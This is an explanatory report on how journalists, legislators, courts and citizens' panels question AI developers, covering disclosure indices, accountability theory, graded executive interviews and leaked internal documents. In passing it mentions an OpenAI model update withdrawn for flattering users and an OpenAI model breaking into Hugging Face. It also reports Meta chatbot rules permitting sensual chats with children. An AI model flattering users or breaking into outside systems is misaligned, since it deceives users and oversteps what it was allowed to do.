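# How journalists, legislators and citizens' panels question AI developers for the public

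## What it means to question a developer on the public's behalf

In AI policy, a developer is a company that trains advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. More than a billion people use these models and others live with their effects, but very few can question a developer and expect a reply. Intermediaries do it for them. Journalists interview executives, legislators call them to hearings, courts order companies to hand over documents, and citizens' panels send companies recommendations. Each channel has its own rules about who picks the questions and whether the company has to answer.

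### What developers know and the public does not

A developer knows what data it trained a model on, how much computing power the training took, how the model did in internal tests and what has gone wrong since. Everyone else has to rely on what the developer publishes and what leaks.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they publish, using 100 items that a company could disclose. The average score was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies revealed least about their training data, their training compute, and what happens once people start using the models. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, since the team rewrote many of the items and added new companies. But some of it is due to companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, one of the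 better scorers, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 and withheld both in 2025.

Asking developers directly has limits. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, sent nine developers a questionnaire about matters that public documents left open, such as protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai replied. The other four did not, and they risked at most a lower grade. The institute counts answering its survey as one of ten indicators of information sharing, on which its expert panel gave grades from B+ to D-. Sometimes the developer does not know the answer. The institute recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, when pressed about a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, conceded that he did not know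 how the company's system had been used.

Anthropic admits at the start of *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI labs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published that December, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, presented a curve showing how Anthropic's models had improved at predicting text, and remarked that labs rarely share this kind of data.

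When a developer gives outsiders access, the public can learn more about its work but still cannot check everything. METR, a group that evaluates AI models and their risks, spent part of autumn 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by stating that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and that METR could disclose that redactions had been made. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster, so readers have to take METR's word for what that evidence showed.

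### Accountability

A company can publish a great deal without being accountable to anyone. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

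Suppose a developer's chatbot has shown some users other people's private conversations, and a parliamentary committee takes the matter up. The company is the actor and the committee is the forum. Bovens warns of the "problem of many hands": so many people contribute to a decision in a large organisation that outsiders can hardly tell who did what, and often the person at the top answers for all of them. The forum could also be a court, an audit office or a single journalist, but it has to be a particular person or body. A press release is not enough, because it goes to people who cannot reply. The company gives its account by explaining what happened and defending it. The obligation to do so may come from a summons, or only from the expectation that a company in trouble holds a press conference. Bovens accepts informal and even self-imposed obligations, as long as the actor does not feel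 free to give whatever account it likes, or none.

The committee then asks questions. It can challenge the facts (how many users, since when?) and whether the conduct was defensible. It reaches a judgement, perhaps that the company was careless. The company may face consequences, such as a fine, a lost contract, or just the discomfort of explaining itself on television.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of a penalty. Some think reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens includes the possibility of a penalty because it separates being held to account from volunteering information. Nobody has to be punished, and the forum doesn't have to impose the penalty itself. An ombudsman can expose a failure and leave parliament to act on it, and a newspaper with no powers can do much the same.

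Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, whose officials must account to parliaments and courts because of the offices they hold. A private developer has no such obligation to a newspaper. The definition is still useful for companies, mostly because it shows which parts are missing. A podcast interview, for example, has an actor, a forum and plenty of questions, but there is often no obligation, and the consequences can be hard to identify.

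### Representation

None of this settles by what right a committee or a reporter acts for anyone else. The usual starting point on that is Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), of which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* has a convenient summary. Four of Pitkin's ideas matter for the questioning of developers:

- Authorised representatives got their position through a recognised procedure, such as an election.
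- Accountable representatives answer to the people they represent, who can punish them, for instance by voting them out.
- Descriptive representatives resemble the people they represent, in background, interests or experience.
- Substantive representatives act in those people's interests, whoever they are and however they got there.

Pitkin treats authorisation and accountability as two sides of "formalistic" representation. She also describes symbolic representation, which depends on whether people accept somebody as standing for them. Accountability in her scheme means that the committee's members answer to their voters, whereas in Bovens's it means that the developer answers to the committee.

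A questioner can have some of these qualities without the others. A senator is authorised by election and can lose the next one, but may resemble the voters very little. A citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lottery to mirror the population, resembles the public but can't be voted out, though some theorists count a lottery as a form of authorisation too. A reporter can claim only to serve the public's interest. It is disputed whether these qualities give any of the three a right to speak for the public.

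### Getting facts out and carrying views in

Questioning a developer for the public can mean finding out what the company did, knew or decided, or it can mean telling the company what people want from it. Bovens's definition of accountability covers only the first. He argues that accountability concerns past conduct, while consultation and participation inform decisions not yet made. Consultation may make those decisions more legitimate, but it lacks justification, judgement and consequences. He has similar doubts about the public panels that organisations set up to report to citizens, because these panels often cannot judge or penalise anyone.

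Questioning a developer on the public's behalf is different from consulting the public, but the two are easy to confuse because both put members of the public, or their stand-ins, in a room with the company. If a developer invites a thousand people to say whether its chatbot should give medical advice, the company learns what they think, but they do not learn how often the chatbot has already given bad advice. A reporter who obtains the company's internal error rates learns that, but not what a thousand people would want done about them. A developer that responds to a demand for its error rates by pointing to the consultation has not answered the demand, even if the consultation was a good one.

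The jobs depend on each other. For example, people asked what share of a developer's computing power should go toward making its models safe will reasonably want to know the current share.

### A test for answers

An answer from a developer deserves a grade on four points.

1. Is it specific? It should state a fact, number, date, document or commitment that could turn out to be false.
2. Can an outsider check it? Somebody who does not work for the company must have a way of finding out.
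3. Is it new? Repeating a published policy may be accurate and specific, and leaves the public where it was.
4. Does the speaker pay if it is false? The price might be a prosecution for perjury, a regulator's fine or a damaged reputation.

Suppose an interviewer asks an AI executive, "How much computing power goes to safety research?" and gets this vague answer: "Safety is at the heart of everything we build, and we invest in it very heavily, more every year." Only "more every year" could be false, and nobody could show that it was without a starting figure. The answer tells the public nothing new, and it creates no consequences for the developer if the safety budget shrinks.

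In the checkable answer, the executive says: "From July to September, 7 per cent of all the chip-hours we ran went to the research teams on this list. An outside auditor has the usage logs and will publish her own figure in March. We have given the same number to the regulator, which can fine us if we made it up." The figure has a numerator, a denominator and a period. It is new to the public, the auditor can contradict it, and the company could be fined for lying. The number may still be disappointing, and a company can pass the test while behaving badly, because the test judges answers by what they let people know.

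In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and publicly promised it 20% of the computing power the company then had. Fortune (2024), citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that it never received that share. OpenAI had disbanded the team before the report appeared. Tech Brew, summarising a *New Yorker* investigation in April 2026, put the team's actual share at 1 to 2%. The pledge had no published schedule and no auditor, so outsiders learned of the shortfall only because insiders talked to reporters.

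Anthropic has since given a better answer. In the September 2026 post, it estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reported. The figure was specific and new, but for now it is hard to check because the company chose the week and did the calculation. Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations who will monitor such figures. A blog post is also not sworn testimony, so a wrong number would mainly harm the company's reputation.

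Questioners also need to check what a percentage is a share of. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that developers regularly disclose how they use their compute and that an independent auditor verify it. Its sample disclosure gives 64% of all compute to research on making models more capable, 4% to other research, which includes safety, and 4% to classifiers that screen for misuse. Most of the rest serves customers or sits idle. A spokesperson could defend describing the non-capabilities research as 4% of all compute or as about 6% of research compute (4 ÷ (64 + 4)), and could also defend adding the classifiers and saying that 8% of all compute goes to safety.

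Compute should be one of the easier subjects to check. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic calling it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Outsiders can already estimate the totals. Epoch AI, a research group, puts OpenAI's capacity in 2025 at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, up from 103,000 in 2023. It estimates from reported figures that about half went to research and half to serving customers, but this doesn't show how much of the research half went to safety.

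Applying the four points also reveals things that a quick reading misses. The Future of Life Institute's questionnaire listed five emergency measures, such as being able to withdraw a model worldwide within twelve hours, and asked developers which they had. Z.ai ticked all five, which is as specific as the form allowed but gives an outsider nothing to check. OpenAI ticked "Other" and wrote several paragraphs. Its answer partly evades the question, but it includes an event that an outsider can check, which is that the company had withdrawn an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users too much. The withdrawal was already public, so it fails on novelty. The grade doesn't account for companies' reasons for answering as they do, such as trade secrets or fear of lawsuits.

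### The channels

| Channel | How it works | What obliges the company to answer | Main job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press interview | A journalist questions an executive, on terms that may limit time, topics or attribution | Nothing formal | Extracting information |
| Internal documents | Insiders pass papers to reporters, or a lawsuit brings them out | Nothing for a leak; a court order in a lawsuit | Extracting information |
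| Legislative hearing | Legislators question a witness in public and may send written questions afterwards | Often only an invitation; a subpoena carries penalties for refusal | Both |
| Citizens' assembly | Residents picked by lottery hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations | Usually nothing | Conveying views |
| Alignment assembly | Organisers, often together with a developer, collect public views on how AI should behave | Whatever the developer has promised | Conveying views |
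| Outside investigation | Specialists examine internal material by agreement with the company | The agreement | Extracting information |

Outside investigation is the newest of these, and its terms vary considerably. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. METR stated in the report that, except where noted, no redactions affected anything important to its conclusions. In its autumn study of Anthropic, METR gave a similar assurance that it had described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, but the redactions in that study removed most of the evidence it had found most informative.

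Questions often pass from one channel to another. In the summer of 2024, a few months after the press reports about the Superalignment team, a group of US senators asked OpenAI in writing whether it would honour the 20% promise. OpenAI replied that it was keeping the promise, which it said had always covered safety work across the whole company over several years.

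## Press interviews with AI company leaders

A chief executive can turn down any interview. When one accepts, the company and the reporter usually agree on conditions beforehand, and these greatly affect whether the public learns anything.

### From request to publication

Reporters normally send interview requests to a company's press office. "There's one of me; there's an army of them," Brooks Barnes, who covers Disney for the *New York Times*, said of the company's public relations staff in Columbia Journalism Review's *One Company, One Beat*. Barnes used to ask whether an executive was free, but now he tells the company what he is writing, offers to hear its side, and says the story will run anyway. This works because a company that refuses loses its say in the story, so a reporter who has no story without the interview can't use the same approach.

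AI developers have been fairly willing to talk to journalists. Steven Levy, a veteran technology journalist who has profiled both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Columbia Journalism Review in 2025 that such companies "want their stories told" and that it suits them "to let a journalist in, somewhat". Anthropic let him sit in on meetings and interview Amodei several times. Levy always tells a company where his story is going.

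The terms of attribution also affect what a reporter can publish. On the record, a reporter can publish what the executive says under the executive's name. On background, according to the journalism institute Poynter, the reporter can use the information but can't name the person who gave it. Off the record, the reporter can't publish it at all. In 2021 the technology site *The Verge* restricted background conversations with company spokespeople. Its editor, Nilay Patel, complained in a passage reproduced by Talking Biz News that companies used these conversations to present their view "without being accountable for it".

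Jon Keegan of The Markup, a newsroom that investigates technology, once asked Google whether a YouTube video about peptides broke the site's rules. A spokesperson answered, on background, that it did not. Keegan replied that his newsroom names spokespeople, and the same man then sent a much fuller statement with details of the policy. He had more reason to get the answer right once his name would appear with it.

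A press officer may also want to attend the interview. In 1984, Levy could phone Microsoft, say he was coming, and talk to Steve Ballmer and Bill Gates with no minder present. Now, he says, even the head of a four-person startup might have a PR firm that wants to sit in.

Interviewers usually have little time. Taffy Brodesser-Akner, who writes profiles for the *New York Times Magazine*, says in Columbia Journalism Review's *How Does Access Work Now?* that a promised two hours is always ninety minutes. Many interviewers respond by asking the hard questions first, which she thinks scares people off. She prefers to let interviewees tell their version and then ask for more time. That is harder at public events. When Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, the host took about thirty minutes and then opened the floor to some 150 people in the hall and another 350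 online. Few people can ask a second question in that setting, so a vague first answer tends to go unchallenged.

After the interview, either side may control the editing. Matthew Belloni, who covers Hollywood, told *Columbia Journalism Review* that a star's publicist can probably get a podcast to cut an awkward moment. Chris Black, who co-hosts the podcast *How Long Gone*, said his show never lets guests approve questions or hear an episode early. Broadcasters also make their own cuts. Bauder (2025) reported an outcry over what CBS had left out of its broadcast in *CBS posts full transcript, video of Trump interview with ’60 Minutes’*. Viewers would not have known what was missing without the full transcript.

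### Access as a bargaining chip

In 2019 Karen Hao, then a junior reporter at *MIT Technology Review*, spent three days inside OpenAI. She told Cadwalladr (2026), in *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’*, that OpenAI, still a non-profit, presented itself as open but controlled what she saw and whom she met. One of her first questions was why the problem OpenAI was working on deserved billions of dollars. Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, paused for about twelve seconds. Hao's profile argued that OpenAI's public story did not match what it was doing. According to Hao, Sam Altman told staff that the article would hurt fundraising and that a public fight would draw more attention to her.

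OpenAI then refused to speak to Hao for three years. *The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025) adds that the company later withdrew an invitation for Hao to interview employees for her book.

Companies can use access to influence coverage without threatening reporters, because anyone who knows what happened to Hao can estimate the consequences of a harsh article. Hao says companies give journalists information a little at a time in exchange for coverage that follows the company's narrative, and that struggling publications accept this because they need the scoops. Even fair coverage may not preserve access. After Levy published his book on Facebook, the company told him that he had done a fair job and that no one would ever get such access again.

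Executives used to want to be on magazine covers, which gave reporters something to offer in return for interviews. Mark Zuckerberg no longer needs reporters. Levy says Zuckerberg can get his message across through podcasters who won't press him, including one who asked where he had gone to college. Similar shows cover AI. Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents* describes *All-In*, whose four hosts are venture capitalists, and a show produced by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that has committed billions of dollars to AI startups. The magazine credits Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast has more than 1.4 million YouTube subscribers, with explaining what the technology can do, but finds him less interested in the legal questions it raises.

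### OpenAI buys a talk show

On 2 April 2026 OpenAI bought the Technology Business Programming Network (TBPN), a live three-hour talk show that airs every weekday. The Next Web (2026) put its audience at about 70,000 viewers an episode and its staff at 11. Its guests had included Zuckerberg, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Altman. *The AI Sector's Crass Bid for Media Domination* (Futrelle, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the price was in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars. TBPN expected more than $30 million in advertising revenue that year, so OpenAI was probably paying more for influence in Silicon Valley than for income.

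When it announced its acquisition of the tech talk show TBPN, OpenAI (2026) promised that the show would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions. Fortune (2026) reported that TBPN's founders have said a clause in the deal protects this independence. Altman wrote that he did not expect the hosts to "go any easier on us", according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026). But the show reports to Chris Lehane, a senior OpenAI executive, and its team will also help with the company's marketing and communications. The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage* adds that TBPN's advertising business will close. Its sponsors had included Google's Gemini division, a direct competitor of OpenAI. Without sponsors, the show will presumably depend on OpenAI for funding. OpenAI's promise of independence is fairly specific, but the announcement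 doesn't make clear who could enforce it.

It is hard to show that the purchase changed what the hosts say. Futrelle, a critic of the show, thought it was known for "puffball interviews" before the sale. In July an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, an online library of open-source AI. Jordi Hays, one of the hosts, responded that wherever there is fear there is also an opening for commercial solutions. He might well have said the same if the show were still independent.

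The larger effect may be on interviewers elsewhere, since a developer with a friendly daily show gives up less by refusing a hostile interview. This effect has limits. *Future*, a web magazine that Andreessen Horowitz launched in 2021 as an alternative to placing stories in the *New York Times*, lasted less than a year and a half. OpenAI's chief executive still gave *Fortune* an interview five months after the company bought TBPN.

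### Four interviews, graded

In March 2024 Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* interviewed Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, about Sora, a model that generated video. VentureBeat noted that the conversation was friendly until about four and a half minutes in, when Stern asked what data OpenAI had used to train Sora. Murati said it was publicly available and licensed data. Stern then asked about specific sources, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024), a blog on AI and copyright, set out the exchange line by line. Asked about YouTube, Murati said, "I'm actually not sure about that." She was also not confident about Facebook or Instagram. She declined to go into details about Shutterstock, a stock image company with which OpenAI had a deal, but confirmed after the interview that it was a source.

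Most of these answers do badly on the test. "Publicly available" covers nearly everything on the open web, so the first answer could hardly have turned out false. "Not sure" described Murati's own knowledge, which nobody else could check. The Shutterstock answer is better because Shutterstock could have contradicted it. It also added a little new information, because the licensing deal was public but its use for Sora had not been confirmed.

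Stern's list of names was still useful because it gave other reporters a precise question to ask. Within weeks, Bloomberg had asked YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, about Sora. He suggested asking OpenAI, then remembered mid-sentence that someone had, saying "I guess they were asked" (Fortune, 2024). Authors and the *New York Times* had already sued OpenAI over its training data, and a court, unlike a reporter, can order the company to disclose what it used.

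Anderson Cooper's best-known question to Amodei, on CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025, was who had elected him and Altman. Amodei had said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies making such large decisions, and Cooper needed no inside information to ask the question. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied (Fortune, 2025). The answer is specific and anyone can check it, but it gave viewers no new information and did Amodei no harm. It is useful as a concession that others can quote when a developer claims to act for humanity. CBS News' written version of the segment, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, includes the remark about being uncomfortable but omits the question.

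According to the same article, Claude was "helping to write 90%" of Anthropic's code. This answer is ambiguous, though it looks more concrete than "no one". It could mean that Claude wrote 90% of the lines, or that engineers used it at some point in 90% of their projects.

Amodei gave a more informative interview in early 2026, hours after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Jo Ling Kent told him that the Pentagon claimed to have accepted both restrictions in principle, and asked why there was no deal. Amodei answered that the Pentagon had given Anthropic three days, and that its proposed text contained escape phrases such as "If the Pentagon deems it appropriate". By putting the Pentagon's account to him, Kent got a description of a document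 that both sides held, so the Pentagon could have corrected him if he had misdescribed it.

Amodei also said in the interview that Anthropic had received no formal notice, only tweets, and that it would challenge any formal action in court. Anthropic later did so, and in October 2026 The Next Web reported that the company had asked a full federal appeals court to rehear the case after a panel upheld the designation by two votes to one.

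CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* lets readers see his weaker answers too. Amodei said Anthropic accepted "98% or 99%" of the military's use cases, but gave no list that anyone could use to check the figure. When Kent asked twice whether the government had abused its power, Amodei would only call its conduct unprecedented, and then "retaliatory and punitive".

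Shontell (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s exclusive interview with Fortune’s Alyson Shontell*, reported two commitments that Altman made in an hour-long interview that September. He said first that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public until 2027. Though dull, this is a very good answer because it was news, it has a date, and investors would notice at once if it were false. He also said he would readily defy OpenAI's investors if he ever had to pause or halt its AI work. As Shontell reports it, this pledge doesn't specify what would require a pause. Altman would decide that himself, so he could break the pledge without anyone outside the company knowing. To make it checkable, he would have to name the test result that would make him stop and say who else would see it.

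### Stenography or access

Interviews are good for putting positions, forecasts and promises on record, with a name and a date. They are much less useful for getting facts that a company wants to keep secret. Even a forecast needs careful wording if people are to check it later. Amodei told *60 Minutes* that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The deadline helps, but because he said "could", he can deny in 2030 that he was wrong, whatever has happened by then. An interviewer could ask him what number of lost jobs would show that he had been wrong.

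Karl Bode, a freelance technology reporter, thinks much of the press doesn't try to challenge executives' claims. In *The Problem with "CEO Said a Thing" Journalism*, a 2026 episode of the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, he describes articles that repeat an executive's claim with no context and no mention of earlier claims that failed. He blames media owners' interests, and he thinks executives pick interviewers who won't push them. He suggests that reporters add a paragraph or two on the speaker's record and how the technology works, and call an academic who has studied the subject. In an article about Altman's pledge to pause, for example, the added text would cover the computing power that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team in 2023.

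Levy defends access on the grounds that an inside story gives everyone material. He doesn't go into a company to trash it, but he also talks to its critics, who can later cite what executives told him. For a profile of Microsoft, he asked for interviews about alleged anticompetitive behaviour as well as about the company's success. He also learns things he had not thought to ask about. While sitting in on Anthropic's meetings, he noticed how often Claude came up, and he made the model a theme of his article. Chris Whipple, who has interviewed White House chiefs of staff and CIA directors, argues that reporters earn access through a record of fairness. Michael Wolff, the author of several books on Donald Trump, goes further and denies that a reporter can get too close. Jemele Hill, a sports journalist, feared she had got too close on one beat and asked to leave it after six years.

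Bode and Levy disagree less than they seem to, because Bode objects to claims that nobody checks, and Levy does check. But Levy's method takes repeated visits and interviews with outsiders, which a daily news story or a one-hour podcast seldom allows. It also depends on the company giving him access. Hao's mentors told her that when a company refuses access, there will be another way to get information. For her book, she interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI executives and employees and drew on the company's internal memos and Slack messages.

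## Internal documents obtained by reporters and courts

A reporter who has a company's internal memo can ask better questions than one who only suspects something. The company can answer "Do you let your chatbots flirt with children?" with a statement about its values, but if the reporter asks "Is this your rulebook, and who approved this page?", it is left to confirm, deny or refuse to comment.

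The reporter usually describes the document to the press office before publication, asks whether it is genuine and sets a deadline. The company doesn't know what else the reporter has. If it denies everything, the reporter can publish the document, and the company must then explain the false denial as well as the original problem. A judge can go further and order a company to hand over records that nobody has leaked, and lawyers can question its employees about them under oath.

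### Vox and OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox revealed what OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. The agreement barred them from criticising the company for life, and even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to passages reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Gizmodo reported that some employees had a week to decide. They had a strong reason to sign, because OpenAI's papers contained a provision for cancelling equity that employees had already earned. People at start-ups often accept lower salaries in return for equity that might one day be worth millions. Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer whom Vox consulted, called such a threat "egregious and unusual".

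Altman wrote on X that weekend that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He admitted that the exit papers had included the provision and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

Anyone could check the admission against Piper's documents. The claim of not having known was harder to test, for the same reason as Murati's "not sure" about YouTube. But Piper had more documents, and four days later, according to Business Insider, Vox published incorporation papers for the company that handles OpenAI's equity. They were dated 10 April 2023 and had Altman's signature, and Piper found several passages giving the company almost unlimited power over former employees' equity. Other executives had signed related papers, including the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap.

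The documents did not prove that Altman had lied, since a signature doesn't show that the signer read every clause, but they made it much harder for the leadership as a whole to claim ignorance. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI was releasing most former employees from the promise not to criticise it. Those people could easily check whether OpenAI kept this commitment, because each knew whether the company had contacted them.

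### Reuters and Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025 Reuters obtained a Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It defined what behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. The rules allowed a chatbot to engage a child in romantic or sensual conversation, generate false medical information, and help a user argue that Black people are dumber than white people, according to the Reuters report published in Dawn as *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025).

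Reuters asked Meta about the document before publishing, and Meta confirmed that it was genuine. According to the version of the story in Global News, Meta said that after receiving the questions it had removed the passages permitting flirtation and romantic roleplay with children, which means the policy changed before most people knew it existed.

Meta also said it had included those passages in error. That is hard to reconcile with the document's list of approvals, which covered the legal, public policy and engineering staff and the chief ethicist. They may all have approved 200 pages without reading every example, which would be a case of Bovens's problem of many hands. Senator Markey's office pointed out in a letter that Meta had used the guidelines internally and had not changed them until Reuters looked into them.

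Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, commented that leaked rulebooks are some of the best documentation of how developers expect their systems to behave. He could see why Meta had kept its rulebook confidential, but found the secrecy frustrating. A rulebook only covers intended behaviour, though. Reuters could show that Meta's rules permitted a sensual chat with a child, but counting such chats would require Meta's logs.

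The leak also let legislators request a specific document without first having to ask whether Meta had such rules. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), Senator Josh Hawley cited the document by title and demanded every draft, redline and final version, along with a list of the products it governed. He asked who had approved the rules and how long they had been in effect.

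### The New Yorker on Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid", but he returned within days. The public never got a full explanation. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of the *New Yorker* published an investigation that drew on the material behind the dismissal. Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire* describes 70 pages of Slack messages and human resources documents that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, had compiled for the board. According to Tech Brew, the reporters also had more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took while at OpenAI, and they interviewed over 100 people.

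The reporters found no single damning document, but Farrow described an accumulation of smaller episodes in which people felt that Altman had told them untrue things. He was speaking with *The New Yorker*'s editor, David Remnick, in WNYC Studios' radio conversation *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*. In one trivial episode, colleagues remembered Altman claiming to be a champion ping-pong player and then turning out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman said it was probably a joke. A more serious allegation is that he deceived board members and executives about the safety testing a product required. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the article's phrase for the memos, "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

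Farrow and Marantz also reported that OpenAI's leaders had once entertained a plan to get China, Russia and the United States to bid against each other for its technology, and that some staff threatened to quit over it. OpenAI replied that this was one of many ideas it had considered for a time, which confirmed that the discussion took place but left open how serious the plan was. According to Marantz, one defence was that the leaders had talked about giving the technology away, not selling it.

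Remnick had interviewed Altman in 2023 and said it was "like interviewing a cloud". Farrow and Marantz spent over a year reporting, and by Farrow's count they spoke to Altman more than a dozen times, including the final fact-check. They could ask him about particular episodes. Even so, Farrow thought Altman's answers about job losses were not very deep, and on that subject the reporters had no document to confront him with.

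In a blog post written just after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, Altman called the article "incendiary" and mentioned a suggestion that it had made things more dangerous for him. He also wrote that he was not proud of being conflict-averse or of how he had handled the dispute with the old board, and he apologised to people he had hurt, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. The apology contains no facts that outsiders could check and no commitments from OpenAI. This may be partly because the complaint was about its chief executive's honesty, whereas Vox and Reuters had each found a clause that a company could delete.

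Sutskever assembled his file to persuade a board to act, so he had no reason to include messages that showed Altman being honest. He and Amodei both later founded companies that compete with OpenAI. Farrow said he got nearly a dozen calls from government officials, investment firms and rivals making claims about Altman's private life. After months of checking, he and Marantz found no evidence for the most persistent of these claims. Some of the dossiers on Altman came from intermediaries of Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI and had paid some of the intermediaries. Farrow thinks the false claims made it harder to see the criticism that had evidence behind it. The magazine's owner, Condé Nast, has a deal with OpenAI, which Remnick disclosed to listeners.

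### The risks for insiders

All three investigations depended on people who shared confidential information. Providing a document gives these people some protection, because a reporter can publish its contents without naming them. It also means readers don't have to rely on an anonymous source's word. However, the company may be able to look up who opened the file.

OpenAI's exit agreement shows how much an insider could lose. Someone who had signed it could not even tell a reporter why they were unable to talk. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that spring after losing trust in its leadership, did not sign, so he could speak to Vox under his own name. Few people can afford to risk most of their savings to do this.

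California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, bars large AI developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to company managers. It doesn't protect an employee who takes the same information to a newspaper.

### Discovery and depositions

In a US civil lawsuit, each side can demand evidence from the other before trial, in a process called discovery. Lawyers send written questions, which the other side must answer under oath, and requests for documents, which can cover years of emails and chat messages. They can also take depositions, normally of up to seven hours, in which a witness answers questions under oath while a stenographer records every word. When Murati declined to go into details about Sora's training data, Stern had no way to make her answer. A lawyer in a deposition can ask again, or show the witness an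 email and ask what it meant. A witness who lies may be prosecuted for perjury, and a judge can penalise a company that hides documents.

Most internal documents that a company hands over in a lawsuit stay between the parties. Judges commonly approve protective orders that let the company mark documents as confidential, which means the other side's lawyers can read them but can't give them to a reporter. The public usually sees a document only when one side attaches it to a motion or uses it as a trial exhibit, and even then the judge may let the company black out parts.

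### Seven million pirated books

In August 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic for copyright infringement. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), issued in June, Judge William Alsup used internal material their lawyers had obtained to describe where the company's books had come from.

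Early in 2021 Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he took at least five million copies from Library Genesis, a pirate library. In July 2022 Anthropic took at least two million more from another, the Pirate Library Mirror. Judge William Alsup put the total at over seven million and wrote that Mann and the company knew the copies were pirated. He also quoted what people at Anthropic had said at the time. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". The company later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons", but it kept them.

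The seven million are copies, and many books appear more than once, including Bartz's novel *The Herd*, which appears five times. The settlement that followed covered 482,460 books from the two pirate libraries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval* (2025). The settlement counted each title once and left out books whose owners had not registered their copyright in time.

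Anthropic did not fully answer when the authors asked which copies in its library it had copied again for other uses. It objected that the question was too broad where it went beyond training for commercially released models, and said it couldn't count all its copying even for those models. It had earlier handed over a spreadsheet showing which data went into which models, but took it back in April 2025. A reporter given these responses could have written that the company declined to comment. Alsup could do more, because Anthropic was asking him to rule that its copying was fair use, a defence it had to prove, and he held the gaps in the record against the company.

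The same procedure is a reason to read the order's account of the facts with some care. The judge was ruling on a motion before trial, and no jury ever weighed the evidence. At that stage he had to draw inferences in the authors' favour wherever the facts were open to dispute. For example, he assumed, as they contended, that the trained models retained compressed copies of the books.

Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, as was scanning print copies that Anthropic had bought, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. Anthropic settled that August for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, without admitting wrongdoing, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. Another judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave the settlement final approval in July 2026. Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) reports that Aparna Sridhar, the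 company's deputy general counsel, called Alsup's decision a landmark for the principle that training AI on books is fair use, and was pleased that authors and publishers had claimed over 91% of the works. The case may not be over, since Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) notes several appeals against the settlement.

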